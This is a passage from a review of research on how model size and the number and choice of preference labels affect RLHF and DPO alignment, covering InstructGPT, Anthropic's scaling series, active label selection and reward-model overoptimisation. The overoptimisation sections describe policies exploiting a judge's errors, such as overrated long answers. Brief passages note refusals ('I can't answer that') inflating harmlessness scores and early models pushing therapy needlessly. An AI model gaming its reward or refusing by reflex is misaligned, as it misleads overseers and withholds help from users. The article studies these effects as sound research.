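
During online training, performance rose for a while and then collapsed. In each update, the policy receives a signal for each answer equal to the reward model's probability that this answer beats the other, minus one half. If the reward model gives one answer a 60% chance of winning, that answer gets +0.10 and the other gets −0.10. The team prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every signal, which they call an affirmative nudge. If the constant were 0.02, the signals would become +0.12 and −0.08. This probably helps because lowering the probability of one answer raises that of everything else, including nonsense, while the nudge keeps some probability on answers the model writes. Lowering the learning rate or going back to a version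 from before the collapse also avoided the problem, but gave worse results.

The online version trains on 256 pairs of answers per update, of which the simulator has labelled only 64. For each of 64 prompts, the policy generates 16 answers and learns from the labelled pair and from the pair with the highest and lowest rewards. It then learns from two more pairs, chosen by reward in the same way, for each of 64 further prompts. Versions without a reward model can't add these unlabelled pairs, and the best one the team built beat offline RLHF but not the online version. This is some evidence that a separate reward model, which DPO removes, can produce larger gains from the same number of labels.

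To choose informative pairs, the team added 100 small networks to the reward model, making it less than 5% larger. The networks start with different random parameters and are trained on the same labels, so their predictions tend to match where the labels settle the matter and differ where they don't. For each prompt, the program checks all 120 possible pairs of 16 answers and picks the one for which the networks' probabilities vary most. If three networks give 50%, 50% and 50% for one pair and 10%, 50% and 90% for another, the averages are the same. But the first pair is probably a matter of taste that another label would not settle, while a label on the second would show which network is wrong. In one of the team's examples, the task is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative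 is "positive" and "Neutral."

The information-directed version needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that the offline version reached with 200,000. This tenfold reduction was measured on 1,000 prompts kept out of training.

The paper's larger figure, a thousandfold saving at one million labels, is an extrapolation. The team fitted both sets of win rates with

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b),

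where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants. Going by the paper's round numbers, the information-directed version needs 50 times as many labels to get from 20,000 to a million, while the offline version needs 5,000 times as many to keep up, from 200,000 to a billion. For this to hold, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the first version as for the second, since log 5,000 / log 50 is about 2.2. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold. If the two values of b were equal, it would stay at ten. The formula also has no ceiling below 100%, while the one Khera and colleagues used always has a ceiling. In both cases the choice of formula decided in advance whether the extrapolated curve would flatten.

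The same simulator supplied the labels and determined the final win rates, so the result shows how quickly a model can learn the preferences of one consistent judge. Asghari and colleagues chose a simulator much larger than the policy so that its preferences would be complex, as human ones are. They also cite Hou and colleagues, who found that standard RLHF gained little from much more preference data. Their own results suggest that those gains were small partly because of how developers collect the data.

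### Choosing which answers to compare

An earlier study, *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), introduced SEA, a method of active selection, in which a program decides what to label. The study tested SEA on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters that had learned to summarise posts. A reward model again supplied the labels and judged the results. SEA picks one of its reward networks at random and takes the answer that network scores highest. It then chooses a second answer whose comparison with the first is most uncertain.

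SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many labels as online training with randomly sampled answers. It did better than both offline and ordinary online training at every model size tested and with each of three loss functions. Of two rival selection methods, one clearly saved labels at 1 billion parameters but was almost no better than ordinary online training at 6.9 billion. The other brought a small improvement at 1 billion and none at the larger sizes. So a saving measured on a small model may not carry over to a larger one.

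The best choice of pair also depends on who does the labelling. For paid annotators, who can look at a bad answer without harm, SEA's mix of a promising answer and an uncertain one worked best. Users of a live product want both answers to be good. A version of SEA that picks two promising answers gave better answers during training, but the model learned more slowly because the answers were too similar.

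Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found that uncertainty can be the wrong guide altogether. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on pairs drawn from the answers of 30 different models, with a language model as the judge. These are the gains on two measures, the average of four tests of the trained model and a test of reward models trained on the same pairs:

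| How the pair was chosen | Trained model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Large predicted gap in quality (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Large predicted gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Qwen3 32B against Qwen3 0.6B, no labels | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Between 5,000 and 10,000 pairs with a large predicted gap gave a better model than 60,000 random pairs. Choosing by uncertainty alone was worse than choosing at random. The apparent conflict with the DeepMind result comes from how the two methods use labels. In the DeepMind system, a label improves the reward model, which then scores many other answers, so labels help most where the reward model is uncertain. DPO trains the policy directly on the labelled pair, so the policy learns little if both answers are about equally good, however uncertain the outcome was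 beforehand.

The method in the last row of the table uses no preference labels. It assumes that a 32-billion-parameter model's answer is better than a 0.6-billion-parameter model's. For DPO, this worked at least as well as any selection of judged pairs, though over half of the gain came from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares the answers. The same pairs were much worse than random ones for training a reward model. The trained model's advantage also shrank with two other loss functions.

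These savings may not carry over to labels from people. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested active selection with crowd workers and found that no method did better than random choice, although the paper's own method had often saved labels with a simulated judge. The tasks were simulated control problems such as mazes, and none of the reward models predicted the crowd's choices well, so this is weak evidence about language models. Still, differences between annotators could make active selection less useful. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that annotators differ in reliability and that how informative a comparison is depends on who answers it. Suppose that, unlike a simulated judge with a single set of preferences, the annotators are split, with half liking short answers and half liking long ones.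 A program that selects uncertain pairs may spend many of its labels on comparing short answers with long ones, and each label will mostly reveal which annotator got the pair.

### What sets the ceiling

The SEA experiments give the strongest evidence that plateaus come from how labels are collected. With the same starting model and DPO throughout, offline training, which uses a fixed set of labels, levelled off lowest, ordinary online training levelled off higher, and SEA higher still. At 1 billion parameters, offline training ended at a win rate of around 70% with all three loss functions, but changing how the labels were collected raised that level. The 70% plateau was therefore not the limit of a 1-billion-parameter model, though it would have looked like one on a chart of offline training alone.

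The language model can also limit the gains. In another variant, Liu and colleagues left the language model unchanged and improved only the reward networks, which picked the best of several answers from the model. The gains stopped once the reward networks had learned what they could, because they couldn't pick an answer that the model didn't generate. Training the language model as well removed this limit.

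A plateau under one method thus gives only a minimum for what a model of that size can learn. To show that the model is the limit, researchers would have to improve the choice of labels, loosen the drift penalty and collect answers from the current policy, and still see no gain. None of these studies did all three. Small and large models reached the same level after training on the records of the simulated societies, but those records were also offline data, so that level may not be their limit either.

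## Small trained models against large untrained ones, 2021 and 2022

The belief that training matters more than size is older than the simulated societies. It goes back to two series of models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, which the companies described in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT. The models are now outdated, but the experiments still matter because each company gave the same feedback to models of several sizes. This makes them better evidence about size than comparisons between different companies' models.

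### A hundredfold difference in size

Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters on the same feedback. About 40 contractors wrote good answers, called demonstrations, to about 13,000 prompts and ranked answers to 33,000. The same reward model scored answers from all three, which makes the effect of the trained model's size easier to see.

The contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of plain GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, even when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. Training can therefore outweigh a hundredfold difference in size when people compare answers to everyday requests. The reinforcement learning run for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending on alignment training would achieve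 more than spending on larger models.

One reason for the result is that GPT-3 often didn't attempt the task. When the researchers asked it in French for a story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, it wrote three more requests for stories instead. Even a small model has an advantage if it tries to write the story.

The type of training data mattered more than the amount. The team also trained two 175-billion-parameter models on collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions, one on about a million examples from FLAN and the other on about a million from T0. The FLAN model won 30% of comparisons against the 175-billion-parameter model trained only on the demonstrations, and the T0 model won 27%, while InstructGPT won 73% against the same opponent.

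The trained models were not better on every measure of alignment. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3, and it wrote less toxic text only when the prompt asked for respectful language. The larger trained models gave more truthful answers than GPT-3, but the 1.3-billion-parameter model was slightly less truthful than an untrained model of the same size.

### Whether size still helped after training

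A small trained model can beat a large untrained one even if size matters a lot. The trained 175-billion-parameter model beat plain GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, which under the Bradley-Terry formula is a gap of log(0.85 / 0.15), or 1.73 units of reward. If the trained 1.3-billion-parameter model were 0.5 units better than plain GPT-3, it would win 62% of its comparisons with GPT-3 and lose 77% of those with the large trained model. Ouyang and colleagues' chart of win rates against the common opponent shows that the trained models improve with size.

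*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reports exact figures for models of different sizes in a related experiment that is closer to a round of conversation. The researchers gave models written feedback telling them to remove offensive words from a sentence, and counted how often the revision was right.

| Model | About 350 million | About 1.3 billion | About 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
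|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 8.7% | 38.5% |
| InstructGPT | 1.6% | 2.5% | 5.4% | 35.6% |

The success rate rose more than fourfold for GPT-3 and more than sixfold for InstructGPT between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. The simulated societies showed no significant improvement over almost exactly the same range. Alignment training did not help, and at 6.7 billion parameters the trained model did significantly worse than the untrained one. This is one narrow task, but it shows that a small trained model can give a better first answer than a large untrained one and still be much worse at acting on a correction.

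### What a prompt does at each size

Anthropic's series had seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the one before. All seven had the same design and were trained on the same kind of text. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) began with the simplest method, a long prompt. The prompt was 4,600 words long and contained 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate.

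The researchers wrote about 200 pairs of answers and checked how often each model favoured the better one. Larger models did somewhat better even without the prompt, and the prompt helped them more than it helped smaller models. With the prompt, larger models also did better on questions about harm, although none of the prompt's 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing anything.

Toxic language is the clearest example of how model size and prompting interact. Larger models wrote more toxic text without the prompt, but toxicity tended to fall with size when the prompt was included. When the opening text was toxic, the larger reductions appeared at about 12 billion parameters.

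Contractors then made about 6,000 comparisons between prompted models of five sizes. Askell and colleagues converted the contractors' choices into Elo scores, where a 100-point lead means a 64% win rate. The score rose linearly with the logarithm of model size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, but hardly changed from 13 to 52 billion.

A plateau had already appeared in 2021, but the researchers did not believe it was real. They thought the 52-billion-parameter model was better and blamed the contractors, who had only brief instructions and an incentive to finish quickly. This is plausible, but they did not repeat the test with better-prepared raters, so the experiment can't show whether the plateau came from the models or the raters.

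Askell and colleagues also used context distillation to remove the need for the prompt, which takes up space in the model's input. They trained a model to give each possible next word fragment the same probability as the prompted model would. This differs from SFT on the 14 conversations. For example, a model with the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next, but training a model on that list doesn't teach it to start with 64. Contractors preferred the prompted models to the distilled ones only 53% of the time.

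### Learning to judge and learning to imitate

A prompt can only bring out what a model has already learned, so the researchers also tried training. They wanted to know whether a model learns more from seeing which of two answers is better than from seeing good answers alone. At each size, they trained some models to reproduce the better answer (imitation) and others to score it higher than the worse one (preference modelling). The preference models used the same loss as Ouyang and colleagues' reward model. In most tests, both kinds of model had to pick the better of two new answers. The imitation model picked the answer to which it assigned the higher probability per word fragment.

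Preference models did much better than imitation models on tasks where answers vary by degree, such as ranking summaries, and their lead often grew with model size. The two methods did about equally well on tasks with a right and a wrong answer, such as telling whether code passes its tests. Askell and colleagues suggest that preference models have this lead because they can learn from mediocre answers without copying them. Imitation training must either discard all but the best answers or teach the model to write mediocre ones.

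These tests measure how well a model judges answers, not how well it behaves. The researchers expected a better judge to produce a better policy in reinforcement learning, but they did not train such a policy here.

### Pretraining the judge

Labels are expensive, so Askell and colleagues added a stage called preference-model pretraining between ordinary pretraining and training on labels. They took millions of pairs of better and worse texts from public Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments and Wikipedia edits that undid suspected vandalism. The preference model learned from these pairs first and then from a small labelled set.

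They measured the benefit as the gain in accuracy for a given number of labelled pairs, averaged over tests of summaries, common sense and ethics. With 500 pairs, the extra stage clearly helped models larger than about 1 billion parameters but had no noticeable effect on smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped the large models, but less.

How the model learned from the public pairs also mattered. If A was better than B, splitting the pair into two lessons worked better than the more obvious method of teaching the model to score A above B. One lesson was that the label "good" fits A better than "bad" does, and the other was that "bad" fits B better than "good" does. Splitting the pairs this way added about 5 percentage points of accuracy with 500 labelled pairs and 2 points with 5,000. The researchers suggest that a model that has learned one complete ranking must unlearn part of it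 when the new task ranks things differently.

The extra stage reduces the number of labels a laboratory has to pay for, but it doesn't reduce the number of human judgements the model depends on. The public pairs, like the Stack Exchange votes used for LIMA, record the choices of a great many unpaid people.

### More labels or a larger judge

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models of the same seven sizes with the full RLHF process. Crowdworkers talked to a model that offered two answers at each turn. They chose the more helpful answer in ordinary conversations, and the more harmful one in conversations where they tried to provoke bad behaviour. The main dataset held about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness, and conversations with improved models later added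 22,000 more for helpfulness.

For preference models trained only on helpfulness, the share of correct predictions roughly followed

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 × log(D / 80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. With natural logarithms, doubling the comparisons adds about 1 percentage point and doubling the parameters about half a point. The formula gives 70.6% for a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 80,000 comparisons. It gives 70.5% for a 52-billion-parameter model trained on half as many. Making the judge four times larger therefore does about as much for its accuracy as doubling the labels.

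Neither term in the formula levels off, but the formula is only a rough fit to one kind of data. On a separate dataset of summaries, accuracy changed sharply somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and no simple formula fitted. Bai and colleagues suspect the change is linked to the 6-billion-parameter model that wrote the summaries.

Comparing answers also becomes harder as the policy improves. The final preference model was right about 74% of the time on answers from the earliest models but only 67% on answers from the latest. Two good answers are harder to tell apart, so returns from further training should diminish even if the policy could still improve.

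### How crowdworkers scored the policies

Bai and colleagues started each policy from a context-distilled model and then trained it with RLHF. Crowdworkers preferred the trained policies by a wide margin over distilled models of the same size. Elo scores rose with size along roughly parallel lines for both groups, so training added about the same amount at every size, and larger models kept their advantage after training. The InstructGPT headline leaves out this comparison, which supports the claims that training helped more than a large increase in size and that size still helped.

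Two features of the experiment may have exaggerated the effect of size. Nearly all the labels were for answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so small policies produced answers unlike those used to train the preference model. The larger policies also trained for longer, because their training was more stable. Even models less than a fiftieth the size of the largest improved.

Training the small policies also involved a large model. In one experiment, the researchers trained every policy against a preference model with 52 billion parameters. In another, they used a preference model of the same size as each policy. The policies trained against small preference models eventually scored badly on separate 52-billion-parameter preference models trained on other labels. We therefore can't conclude from a good small policy that a laboratory with only small models could have produced it.

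### The alignment tax and the alignment bonus

An alignment tax is a loss of ability on other tasks caused by alignment training. Ouyang and colleagues found one in reading comprehension, common-sense completion and translation from French. To reduce it, they mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage, so that each update rewarded good answers and also kept the model good at predicting ordinary text. This reduced the declines on every test and took the models past GPT-3 on common-sense completion, but they still lagged behind it on reading comprehension and translation. A stronger drift penalty worked less well, because it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the lost abilities.

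In Anthropic's series, RLHF lowered small models' average score on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and language. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models scored higher after RLHF when they answered without worked examples, and about the same when they had them. Bai and colleagues call the improvement an alignment bonus. They also applied RLHF to models already specialised in Python code. Small models then wrote worse programs and large ones wrote better programs, although the feedback contained almost no programming.

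RLHF improved the large code models modestly, and a prompt with a few conversations and coding examples improved them slightly more. Askell and colleagues had seen a similar split by model size the year before, when their long prompt made small models worse at programming and the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models better. A plausible explanation is that small models can't use the instructions as large ones can, so the extra text interferes with the task.

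Bai and colleagues put the boundary at about 10 billion parameters, but they tested no model between 2.7 and 13 billion, so the boundary could lie anywhere in that gap. The change may also have looked more sudden than it was because the test questions listed the possible answers, which helped large models and hurt small ones. The feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited large models better.

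Later results don't support the claim that alignment training generally makes models below 10 billion parameters less capable. Neither Stable Alignment nor the safety examples of Bianchi and colleagues lowered LLaMA 7B's scores on general ability tests, though its MMLU score was already so close to chance that it could hardly fall. Further SFT did often lower the scores of the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B. These models had similar numbers of parameters, so the loss must also depend on the method and on what the model has already learned. None of these studies repeated Anthropic's experiment, which used the same feedback and RLHF on models of many sizes. They also tested single questions, whereas the losses in *MINT* appeared on problems that take several turns.

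### Helpful and harmless at once

Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, since a model that refuses every request is useless and one that complies with every request will help with crimes such as burglary. Bai and colleagues measured this conflict by training preference models on 42,000 comparisons with different proportions of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. A model trained only on helpfulness did far worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer, as did one trained only on harmlessness at picking the more helpful answer.

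Larger preference models handled a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data better, and the exact proportions affected them less. Raising the weight that training gave to harmlessness mistakes from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter one. Large models may be better at judging whether a request is reasonable and then applying the right standard.

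This result applies to judges, and full-size policies could still go wrong. Some early versions recommended therapy at any sign of displeasure. The crowdworkers had marked the more harmful answer in each provocative exchange, so the training data showed what to avoid but contained few thoughtful replies. The team partly solved the problem by using more ordinary requests in the reinforcement learning stage.

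A side experiment repeats the InstructGPT comparison on a smaller scale. To detect harmful requests, the researchers measured how much a model's internal activity on a new request differed from its activity on ordinary ones. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranked a random harmful request as stranger than a random ordinary one, so guessing scores 0.5. With no harmful examples, the best detector, built on the 52-billion-parameter model, scored about 0.85. With ten, a detector built on the 13-million-parameter model scored 0.86. Ten examples therefore made up for a 4,000-fold difference in size, although the largest model reached 0.94 with the same ten.

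### Why some curves rise and others stay flat

These results seem to conflict with the finding of Liu and colleagues that GPT-3 improved little between 6.8 and 175 billion parameters. Part of the difference is that the GPT-3 models in the simulated societies had no alignment training, whereas Anthropic's clearest gains from size came from models with a long prompt or RLHF. Without either, Anthropic's models became more toxic with size. A larger base model may be more able to behave well without being more likely to do so.

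In the experiment with offensive words, the larger GPT-3 used clear criticism much better than the smaller one did. In the simulated societies, however, the criticism it received came from untrained copies of itself.

The judges also differed. Hurried contractors saw almost no difference between models with 13 and 52 billion parameters in 2021, and a language model using a seven-point scale may have missed differences in 2023. Some real gains are also small. If the formula from Bai and colleagues holds beyond the sizes they tested, going from 6.8 to 175 billion parameters raises a preference model's accuracy by about 2.3 percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting that gain at the 5% significance level would take around 6,000 comparisons for each model.

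Finally, the questions in the simulation invited harmful answers, and small models may catch up more easily in harmlessness than in other parts of alignment. Bai and colleagues note that a reply such as "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good score on such questions, and that a model only has to recognise the request as harmful to give it. Once a model can do that, more parameters can't raise its harmlessness score much further, though they may still make its answers to ordinary requests more useful.

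## Whether larger models learn aligned behaviour from less data

If larger models needed fewer feedback labels, a laboratory could offset part of the cost of a larger model by collecting fewer of them. To test this, researchers have to vary both model size and the amount of feedback. Few have done so, and several well-known results measure something slightly different.

### Game agents of three sizes

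In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained a model to play a video game, using the same training stages as for a chatbot. In the game, *Bleeding Edge*, each player starts on a small island and runs for about ten seconds to one of three jumppads, which launch the player onto the main map. The researchers wanted an agent that always takes the pad they choose. The agent sees only the screen and controls the buttons and joysticks.

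The main agent had 103 million parameters. After learning to imitate 9,875 hours of human play, it reached one of the pads in 56% of its runs. Supervised fine-tuning on 300 successful runs, 100 for each pad, raised this to 89%. A program then supplied the preference labels. It ranked runs that reached the chosen pad highest, followed by runs that reached another pad and then runs that reached none. Within each group, it ranked shorter runs higher. A reward model was trained on these labels, and reinforcement learning followed.

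To test the effect of size, the team trained agents with 4, 25 and 103 million parameters from scratch on the 300 runs alone. The smaller agents more often failed to reach any pad. During reinforcement learning, the larger agents' success rates generally rose faster, but the results were noisy, and the middle-sized agent's bias towards the right-hand pad made the trend less clear.

The pretrained agent learned to go left much better than an agent of the same size trained from scratch, but it learned to go right less well. Half of all runs start on the right-hand side of the island, yet only 1% of the pretrained agent's successful runs to the right-hand pad started there. Because the agent almost never reached that pad from the right-hand side, reinforcement learning had almost nothing to reward there. Training the agent to imitate the best-scoring fifth of the recorded runs before reinforcement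 learning largely solved the problem.

The success on the left may have a similar cause. Before reinforcement learning, the pretrained agent already reached the left-hand pad in over 30% of its runs, while the agent trained from scratch did so in under 10%. Training updated the parameters after each batch of 16 runs, so the pretrained agent began with about five successes per batch on average and the other agent with fewer than two. The pretrained agent therefore had more good behaviour to learn from, even if it was no better at learning.

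This part carries over to language models, because RLHF also trains a model on answers it writes itself. If a model refuses a harmful request tactfully in only one of a hundred answers, there is little good behaviour for the training to reinforce. If a larger model does so in ten of a hundred, it may improve faster for that reason alone.

The trend with size is less informative, because even the largest agent was less than a tenth the size of the smallest InstructGPT model, and learning speed was measured in runs of the game, which need no labels. The agents of different sizes all used reward models trained on about 500,000 comparisons, covering every possible pairing of 1,000 recorded runs. Jelley and colleagues expect a shortage of labels to affect larger and pretrained agents less, but they did not test this.

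Pretraining reduced the number of comparisons the reward model needed. A reward model that used the main agent's internal representation of the game predicted over 90% of preferences correctly after only about 100 comparisons. Reward models that used a random transformation of the image did worse at every number of comparisons tested.

### Starting level, gain and final level

A model's starting level is its score before alignment training, its final level is its score afterwards, and the gain is the difference. Suppose a small and a large model train on the same labels, and a judge scores them out of 100:

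| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 60 |
| After 1,000 labels | 55 | 68 |
| After 10,000 labels | 60 | 70 |
| Gain | 20 | 10 |

The large model gains half as much from training as the small one but still ends 10 points higher. A study that reports only gains would correctly show that training helps small models more, and one that reports only final levels would correctly show that size still matters.

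"Less data" is also ambiguous. The large model needs no labels to reach 60 points, while the small one needs 10,000. But each model gets most of its gain from the first 1,000 labels (75% for the small model and 80% for the large one), so by that measure the large model hardly learns faster. The comparison also depends on the highest score this judge gives. If that is 80 points, each model has closed exactly half of the gap between its starting score and the maximum.

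The simulated-society training followed this pattern. PaLM 2 Unicorn gained far less than LLaMA 7B but still finished slightly ahead. In Anthropic's 2022 series, however, RLHF improved models of every size by about the same amount, so the larger models kept their lead.

A larger model can also gain more because of how researchers define the starting level. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) gave models 62 scenarios about treating casualties when resources are short. Each scenario tests an attribute such as fairness or risk aversion, and the researchers prompted the model to act as someone with a lot or a little of it. To measure the starting level, they left out this instruction and scored the model's choices against both the high and low targets. A choice that is right for one target is wrong for the other, so every model must average 50%.

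With the instruction, Llama 2 averaged 62% at 7 billion parameters and 78% at 13 billion. The researchers then had each model answer ten times, five for the target and five for its opposite, and counted the answers for the opposite target as votes against. This raised the averages to 75% and 85%. Because the definition gave both models the same starting point, the larger model's whole advantage appears as a gain. Mistral 7B reached 83% with the same method, so the difference between model families was about as large as the difference between sizes. The experiment involved no training, so it tests how well models use an instruction.

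### How many labels a larger judge needs

RLHF first uses the labels to train a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI varied the reward model's size and the number of labels, using GPT-3-style models and the InstructGPT prompts. Human labels for so many experiments would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of those pairs.

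With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that threshold they all improved with more comparisons, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Gao and colleagues warn that finding a similar threshold at every size contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings and may be an artefact of their set-up.

They also checked whether the reward models simply needed longer training. Training on the same labels four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score after optimisation, but training once on four times as many labels improved it substantially.

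The threshold of 2,000 comparisons may not apply to current models. Aouad and colleagues started at 600 comparisons, and their law for the gain from more labels fitted well at all three sizes of reward model, so performance probably doesn't stay flat up to 2,000. Their smallest model has 0.6 billion parameters, 200 times as many as the smallest in the 2022 study, and was pretrained much more recently.

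Aouad and colleagues test each model size with different numbers of labels, but their experiment doesn't settle which size needs fewer labels. They compare how well different formulas fit the curve at each size, not how many labels each size needs for the same gain. Two curves can have the same shape even if one is higher or steeper.

Their theory suggests one way size could matter. Their upper limit on the gain depends on the number of comparisons M only through the product pM, where p is the share of answers relevant to a prompt. They describe p as a rough measure of how well labels generalise from one prompt to another. If a larger model could apply each label to ten times as many prompts, the limit would be the same with a tenth of the labels. But p doesn't depend on the model in their theory, and nobody has measured whether it grows with model size in this way.

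### How far a policy can follow its judge

A policy trained for long enough to maximise a reward model's score will produce answers that the reward model overrates. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may give longer answers higher scores even when they are too long. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation and measured how it depends on the size of the reward model.

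They tested two ways of using the judge. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers, the reward model picks one, and the policy's parameters don't change. The other way is reinforcement learning. They measured how far each moves the model's output from the starting policy with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if every answer is exactly as probable as before. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Their distance d is the square root of this, or about 1.2 for the best of 10 answers and 2.4 for the best of 1,000. The gain in the gold model's score followed

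best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d).

The constant α sets how quickly the true score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the judge's errors lower it later. The first curve peaks at d = α / 2β, where the gain is α² / 4β. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, falls to 0.8 at d = 4 and reaches zero at d = 5. Halving β doubles both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

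In both cases β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, so a policy could be optimised further against a larger reward model and reach a higher true score. In reinforcement learning, α was almost the same for reward models of every size. More labels also raised the true score and reduced overoptimisation, though the constants changed less regularly with the number of labels than with reward model size.

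Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same error on held-out labels withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that error through size or through data. Parameters and labels therefore seem to be partly interchangeable for reward models. Similarly, in the formula from Bai and colleagues, making the reward model four times larger helps about as much as doubling the labels.

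Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the formula for reinforcement learning to DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Smaller models also relied more on simple features such as length. Small and large models may therefore learn different behaviour from the same labels, and scores from a judge biased towards long answers may not reveal the difference.

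### Larger policies under the same judge

The evidence that size speeds up learning is weaker for the policy itself. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters under the same reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but still did better overall. Their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold model's score was nearly the same for both.

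The researchers expected a larger policy either to exploit the judge's errors sooner or to make better use of the same number of training steps, but they saw neither. One explanation they offer is that a larger policy only starts with a better model of how people answer, which raises its starting level without changing what happens during training. They tested only two policy sizes and acknowledge that they may have missed trends.

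Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) later extended the range to 200 billion parameters in *Does RLHF Scale?* They trained more than 20 policies and reward models of 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters, mostly from the Chinese GLM family. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, RLHF raised the average score on tests of mathematics, science and programming by 4.4 percentage points for the 9-billion-parameter policy, but by only 1.9 points for the 200-billion-parameter policy.

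The largest policy probably didn't gain less just because it had less room to improve. The 9-billion-parameter policy averaged about 32% on the three tests before RLHF, so its gain of 4.4 points removed 6.5% of its errors. The largest policy gained 1.9 points, and it would have had to start at about 71% for that to be the same share of its errors. That would have been a very high score on these tests in 2024. The reward model may have been too weak to teach a policy six times its size, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Hou and colleagues report that gains also shrank with policy size under a 200-billion-parameter reward model. They suspect that errors in the reward model limit the gains.

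These are tests of reasoning, where most of the feedback is about whether an answer is correct, so they are indirect evidence about helpfulness or harmlessness. The study also included AlignBench, a test of general chat in Chinese. A 32-billion-parameter reward model led to better reasoning than a 9-billion-parameter one, but the smaller one led to clearly better results on AlignBench. The researchers suggest that the larger reward model learned the noise in the preference labels along with the preferences.

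Even in reasoning, the larger judge brought modest improvements. These are the average scores of the 9-billion-parameter policy on five tests of reasoning and knowledge, with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF:

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 50.7 |
| 9B judge, 4 answers per prompt | 52.3 |
| 32B judge, 4 answers per prompt | 53.5 |
| 9B judge, 16 answers per prompt | 53.0 |
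| 32B judge, 16 answers per prompt | 53.6 |

The larger judge added 1.2 points with four answers per prompt and 0.6 with sixteen. It was much more useful for picking the best of several answers than for training the policy to write better ones.

The study's often-cited finding that more data soon stopped helping applies to the prompts used in the reinforcement learning stage, not to the labelled data used to train the reward model. The team collected over 200,000 prompts for that stage, where the reward model does all the scoring. The reward kept rising throughout training, while scores in mathematics and programming improved quickly at first and then hardly at all. On a set of 11,000 mathematics questions, however, both more labelled questions and more solutions per question made the reward model better at picking correct answers. For the same total amount of data, adding questions helped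 more than adding solutions per question, and the improvement was nearly linear in the number of questions.

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that adding prompts can reduce performance. Its method selects which prompts to use for reinforcement learning. Performance fell when the share of newly collected data rose from 10% to 20% and then 50%, which the paper attributes to a shortage of good prompts. Prompts selected with a small model also helped a larger one, so a laboratory may be able to save compute by using a small model for some of the selection.

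SFT may benefit larger models more, since their lead over smaller models tended to grow with the number of examples in Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments. But small models can also learn from fewer labels, since SEA reduced the number of labels needed at every model size tested.

### Human-like conversation at seven sizes

Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, used DPO to train seven models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on the same 7,175 preference pairs, to make them sound like people in conversation. This goal is narrower than making them helpful, honest and harmless, but it was the same for every model.

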